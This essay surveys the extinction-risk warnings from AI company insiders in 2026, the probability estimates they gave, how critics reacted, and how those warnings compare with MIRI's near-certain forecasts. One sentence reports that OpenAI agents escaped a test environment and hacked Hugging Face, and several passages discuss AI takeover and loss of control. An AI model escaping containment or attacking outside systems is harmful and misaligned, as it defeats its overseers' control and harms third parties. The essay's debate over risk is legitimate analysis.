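Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of training large models there and at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, which said that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that senior people toned this down for the press. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon also accused Anthropic of racing to superintelligence because it thought it was the only responsible laboratory.

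Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and once worked at MIRI, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

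Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board the next day. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him warning that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". This is close to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, apart from the word "could".

Later that week, Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, carried a warning from Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He said humanity could face extinction in three years and needed regulation soon. He reportedly put the chance of extinction at 70 percent with neither regulation nor a slowdown, but that figure is second-hand.

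The nonprofit Palisade Research collected video testimonies from current and former AI company staff. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at at least 10 percent and called this "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post in late September.

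Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent and called for a pause in AI development. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) reported two figures that Christiano gave in a public lecture in November.

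| Speaker | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Williams (as reported) | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or slowdown |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies | None, but actions in the next 2 to 10 years decide it | None stated |
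| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | None stated | The fastest possible development |
| Christiano | Perhaps 20% | People are dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | One year | None stated |

Some of these estimates are less moderate than they look next to a p(doom) of 95 percent. Hubinger's 10 percent, spread evenly over a decade, is about 1 percent a year. Christiano's 20 percent is for a single year, and the same risk every year for ten years would compound to 89 percent. He didn't say it would repeat, and his figure includes outcomes in which people survive. But someone who says 95 percent with no deadline could easily be less worried about next year than Christiano is.

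MIRI's own public number no longer stood out either. International Business Times UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026) reports that Soares put the risk of extinction within a decade above 50 percent, which is close to Irving's estimate and possibly below Williams's. Soares may not have softened, since "above 50 percent" could mean 95 percent, and the estimate excludes any catastrophe after that decade. Although Soares has run MIRI for years, the editors introduced him in the headline by his old job at Google, presumably because they thought readers would take an engineer more seriously.

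### Why September was different

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with earlier warnings from more senior people. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely and put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He had much better credentials than Hubinger and gave about the same number, but his warning drew no comparable reaction.

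Christiano's case is an even closer comparison because the speaker is the same. In 2023 he said on a podcast that there was maybe a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and perhaps an even chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023). He gave similar percentages in November 2026. The biggest changes were in how soon he expected the danger and how ready people were to hear about it.

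The public had several new reasons to listen. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and The Jerusalem Post dates the growth of public alarm to that incident. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Americans had also turned against data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction, and Lichtenberg cites a survey in which 77 percent worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. Senators as far apart politically as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders reacted to the warnings within about two days.

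Lichtenberg adds that attention to a claim can generate more attention. In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and others then repeat it for the same reason. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones, so 100 million views are weak evidence about whether Coxon was right. They are also weak evidence about machine learning researchers, who can have made up only a tiny share of the viewers.

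Hubinger's reply may be weak evidence that the speaker matters. Axios thought Coxon's warning became much more explosive once Hubinger backed it. But his post combined his senior position with a percentage and an admission that Anthropic lacked a plan, and nobody can say which of them had the effect. The commentator Andrew Doyle did point to the speakers. He admitted that it is tempting to dismiss such warnings as doom-mongering, but thought these were different because many came from people with "formidable credentials".

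### Two mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman turned to AI safety in 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman abandoned mathematical research because he saw little future for the kind he enjoyed and because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. In early September, Tsimerman announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute.

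Tsimerman made his decision more than a month before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings can't have caused it. He had already written a paper with Andrew Critch that classifies the ways AI might cause extinction. His first reason doesn't depend on anybody's p(doom), because a mathematician who expects machines to take over theorem-proving has cause to look for other work even if the machines are harmless.

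Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed to join the institute's scientific advisory panel although he was less worried than Tsimerman. He didn't know how worried he ought to be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think about it. He thought mathematicians had suitable training. If they reduced the risk by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. In October he wrote that he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position on the risk.

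Gowers had encountered the most pessimistic version of the argument long before, in January 2025, when he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He suspects this was because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky did and offered little beyond beginners' arguments. His main one was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He says he resolved to think harder about the subject only when he agreed to join Tsimerman's panel. An invitation from a fellow mathematician therefore prompted him to do so when the conversation with Yudkowsky hadn't, although AI had also improved enormously in the meantime.

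MIRI's arguments did prove useful to him. Jessica Wang, another mathematician who had moved towards AI safety, gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a conference dinner. He read it within 24 hours, found it better than reviews had led him to expect and replanned his essay largely as a response to it. He had also avoided the book because he feared it would oblige him to act, much as he had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for fear of having to give up meat.

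This is only one reader, and he isn't a machine learning researcher. The book's reputation and frightening conclusion kept him from reading it for a year, but they didn't stop him from learning from it once a colleague gave it to him. If many researchers are like him, MIRI's problem is getting people to start reading, and friends in their own profession can solve it.

No comparable story has emerged of a machine learning researcher who took up alignment because of the September warnings. The Anthropic employees who publicly supported Coxon, such as Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, were already safety researchers.

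### Ten percent as an outrageous claim

Bryan Cantrill, who builds computers, was appalled by Hubinger's estimate. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, describes a prank in which he and some friends told a crowded student computer room that a virus was spreading through the machines. People panicked and lost work, and some still believed in the virus after the pranksters confessed. He thinks technologists who talk about extinction exploit the same trust. The number of frightened experts then starts to look like evidence, even though many of them caught the fear from one another.

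Cantrill also objects that Coxon mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how they would kill everyone, and that Coxon isn't an expert on either. He adds that building things takes more than intelligence, because somebody has to act in the physical world, where AI has only as much power as people give it and robots can't yet replace people. He concludes that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. All of these points would apply at least as well to Yudkowsky's 99 percent estimate.

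Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, agrees with Cantrill but objects mainly to using a percentage. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate, though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could at least study earlier outbreaks. Gold accepts that technical people can use such probabilities to compare and revise their beliefs. In public, he wants them to explain what could go wrong and leave the number out.

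Yudkowsky gives much the same advice about p(doom), so Gold can't be objecting to extreme estimates as such. Following that advice has a drawback, though, because "AI could kill everyone" is equally true whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion, and a politician considering a halt needs to know which the speaker means. Irving tried to avoid both problems by giving his figure of 50 percent, saying immediately that he claimed no precision, and explaining that the figure reflected unresolved basic disagreements about AI.

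Listeners may not notice such qualifications. Axios points out that a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) complained of "sweeping predictions presented with unwarranted certainty" and called predictions that AGI will soon kill us all irresponsible. He was responding partly to Coxon's warning, although Coxon had said only that AI "could" kill everyone, and Hubinger's figure leaves room for a nearly 90 percent chance of surviving the decade.

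Others rejected a premise of the argument, so the size of the estimate made little difference to them. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport, a computer scientist, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. Nathan Hamiel, a technology writer, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said the worries were "made up", as Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*.

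The longest argument of the autumn, between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, was also mostly about premises. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker declined in an open letter that set out four objections. Alexander (2026) quotes the objection about intelligence in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker thinks pessimists wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to humans and then to an all-knowing machine. He argues that real systems are good at some problems and bad at others, and that they can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting.

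Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that abilities tend to rise together, across animal species and across generations of AI models, and that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just below the human level. He added that Pinker had doubted such progress since 2019, and that the models had kept improving. Alexander has the better evidence on this point. It supports the claim that AI will become very capable, but has no bearing on whether AI will be hostile.

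Pinker (2026) answered in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which put Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. It presented this estimate alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker thus credited Alexander with a "forecast of an AI doomsday", although Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive.

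### New objections to new speakers

Warnings from AI company employees gave critics reasons for suspicion that don't apply to MIRI. Some people took Hubinger's post as a deliberate attempt to make Anthropic's products sound powerful just before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. This suspicion predated the September warnings. In 2025, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter signed "Andrew" in the newsletter The Batch, claimed that a few entrepreneurs used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, and that large companies used them to burden competitors with regulation.

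Insiders who kept their jobs also looked inconsistent. Wilkins asked why researchers who think their products could wipe out humanity don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". One answer is that a safety researcher may think a careless replacement would do more harm. MIRI doesn't need such an answer, because it builds no such products and asks governments to stop others from building them.

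Critics did not always accept the speakers' credentials either. Gold pointed out that Hubinger had graduated from college only in 2019, and Cantrill noted that Coxon was 27. Gold wanted speakers to have broad experience of biology, infrastructure, government and how complex systems fail. Christiano and Irving have longer careers in AI, but they couldn't meet that standard either, and it is hard to think of anyone who could.

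The insiders' warnings also drew the complaint that they offered no remedy. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, also objects that Coxon failed to answer the most essential question, what people were supposed to do about it. Readers of "Death with Dignity" had asked much the same question in 2022.

### What only near-certainty has to answer

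A 10 percent estimate therefore drew many of the same objections that people raise against MIRI: there is no track record, no detailed mechanism and no clear remedy, and the claim spreads fear. Irving concedes a version of the complaint about testability, since he expects the main disagreements to last until it is too late to change course. Probability theory helps explain why a lower number made so little difference to some critics. The table shows how much evidence, in bits, would move people from various starting points to 10 percent and to 95 percent.

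| Starting estimate | Bits needed to reach 10% | Bits needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 16.8 | 24.2 |
| 1% | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 8.5 |

Someone who starts at one in a million needs more than two thirds as much evidence, measured in bits, to accept Hubinger's estimate as to accept MIRI's, so both claims seem extraordinary to that person. A researcher who starts at 5 percent, the usual median in surveys of the field, needs only about one bit to reach 10 percent but almost eight times as much to reach 95 percent. If near-certainty by itself puts anyone off, it should be these moderately worried researchers. They are also the people most likely to take up alignment, and they wrote few of the angry essays in September.

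Some objections still apply only to estimates like Yudkowsky's, or at least apply much more strongly to them. One is overconfidence. Hubinger can admit that Cantrill may well be right about robots and still say 10 percent, but someone who says 95 percent can't admit that and keep their estimate. Another is that 95 percent can't be a way of expressing ignorance. Irving's coin flip arguably can, although people who know nothing about a danger don't usually put its probability at one half.

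The last concerns the value of ordinary work. Reducing the risk by Gowers's 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation at any level of risk, but measured in log odds, it takes about 24 times as much progress when the chance of survival is 1 percent as when it is 50 percent. A mathematician who accepts Irving's estimate therefore has good reason to pursue a modest idea, while one who accepts Yudkowsky's may doubt that it matters.

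### Moderate by comparison, or guilty by association

Yudkowsky's certainty might have helped the insiders by making 10 percent sound cautious. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme wing changes how people see its moderates, for better or worse. Lichtenberg describes a related idea, the Overton window, or the range of positions politicians can safely hold. The window can shift as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe, and MIRI had been repeating its warnings for two decades.

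Some evidence of such a contrast comes from people who already follow the debate. Alexander gave his one-in-three estimate in a post explaining why he was not as much of a doomer as some people. A one-in-three chance of human extinction would not be reassuring in most fields, and it can seem so here only in comparison with much higher estimates. Gowers similarly remarks that in some circles a 30 percent chance that AI kills everyone within five years is not an extreme position.

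The effect seems limited to those circles. Many readers of Coxon's post were just learning that AI researchers discuss p(doom), so they had no 99 percent estimate to compare with Hubinger's 10 percent. Cantrill and Pinker knew the debate and were still not reassured. The surveys of machine learning researchers also don't show that MIRI's example raised the median estimate of doom.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the opposite view of extreme voices. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that some of the "least sensible voices" became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He thinks they put people off by sounding like preachers or science fiction writers, and demanded drastic measures that the evidence didn't support. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarised and gridlocked. He names nobody, though Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt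 in TIME during those years. Amodei runs one of the companies that such a halt would stop, and he gives his impression of the damage without trying to measure it.

Later events suggest that any damage was not permanent. Cruz and Sanders responded to the September warnings from opposite ends of American politics, and that month Amodei called for the industry to slow down. If Yudkowsky had kept quiet in 2023, the politicians might have acted sooner, or they might not have understood what Coxon was talking about.

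The coverage of Christiano's November lecture is the clearest sign of guilt by association. Wilkins called the lecture a "bizarre appearance" and wrote that Christiano's remarks would fit in on the LessWrong forums, which Wilkins described as a community of cynics. Christiano had spent years on those forums arguing that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic.
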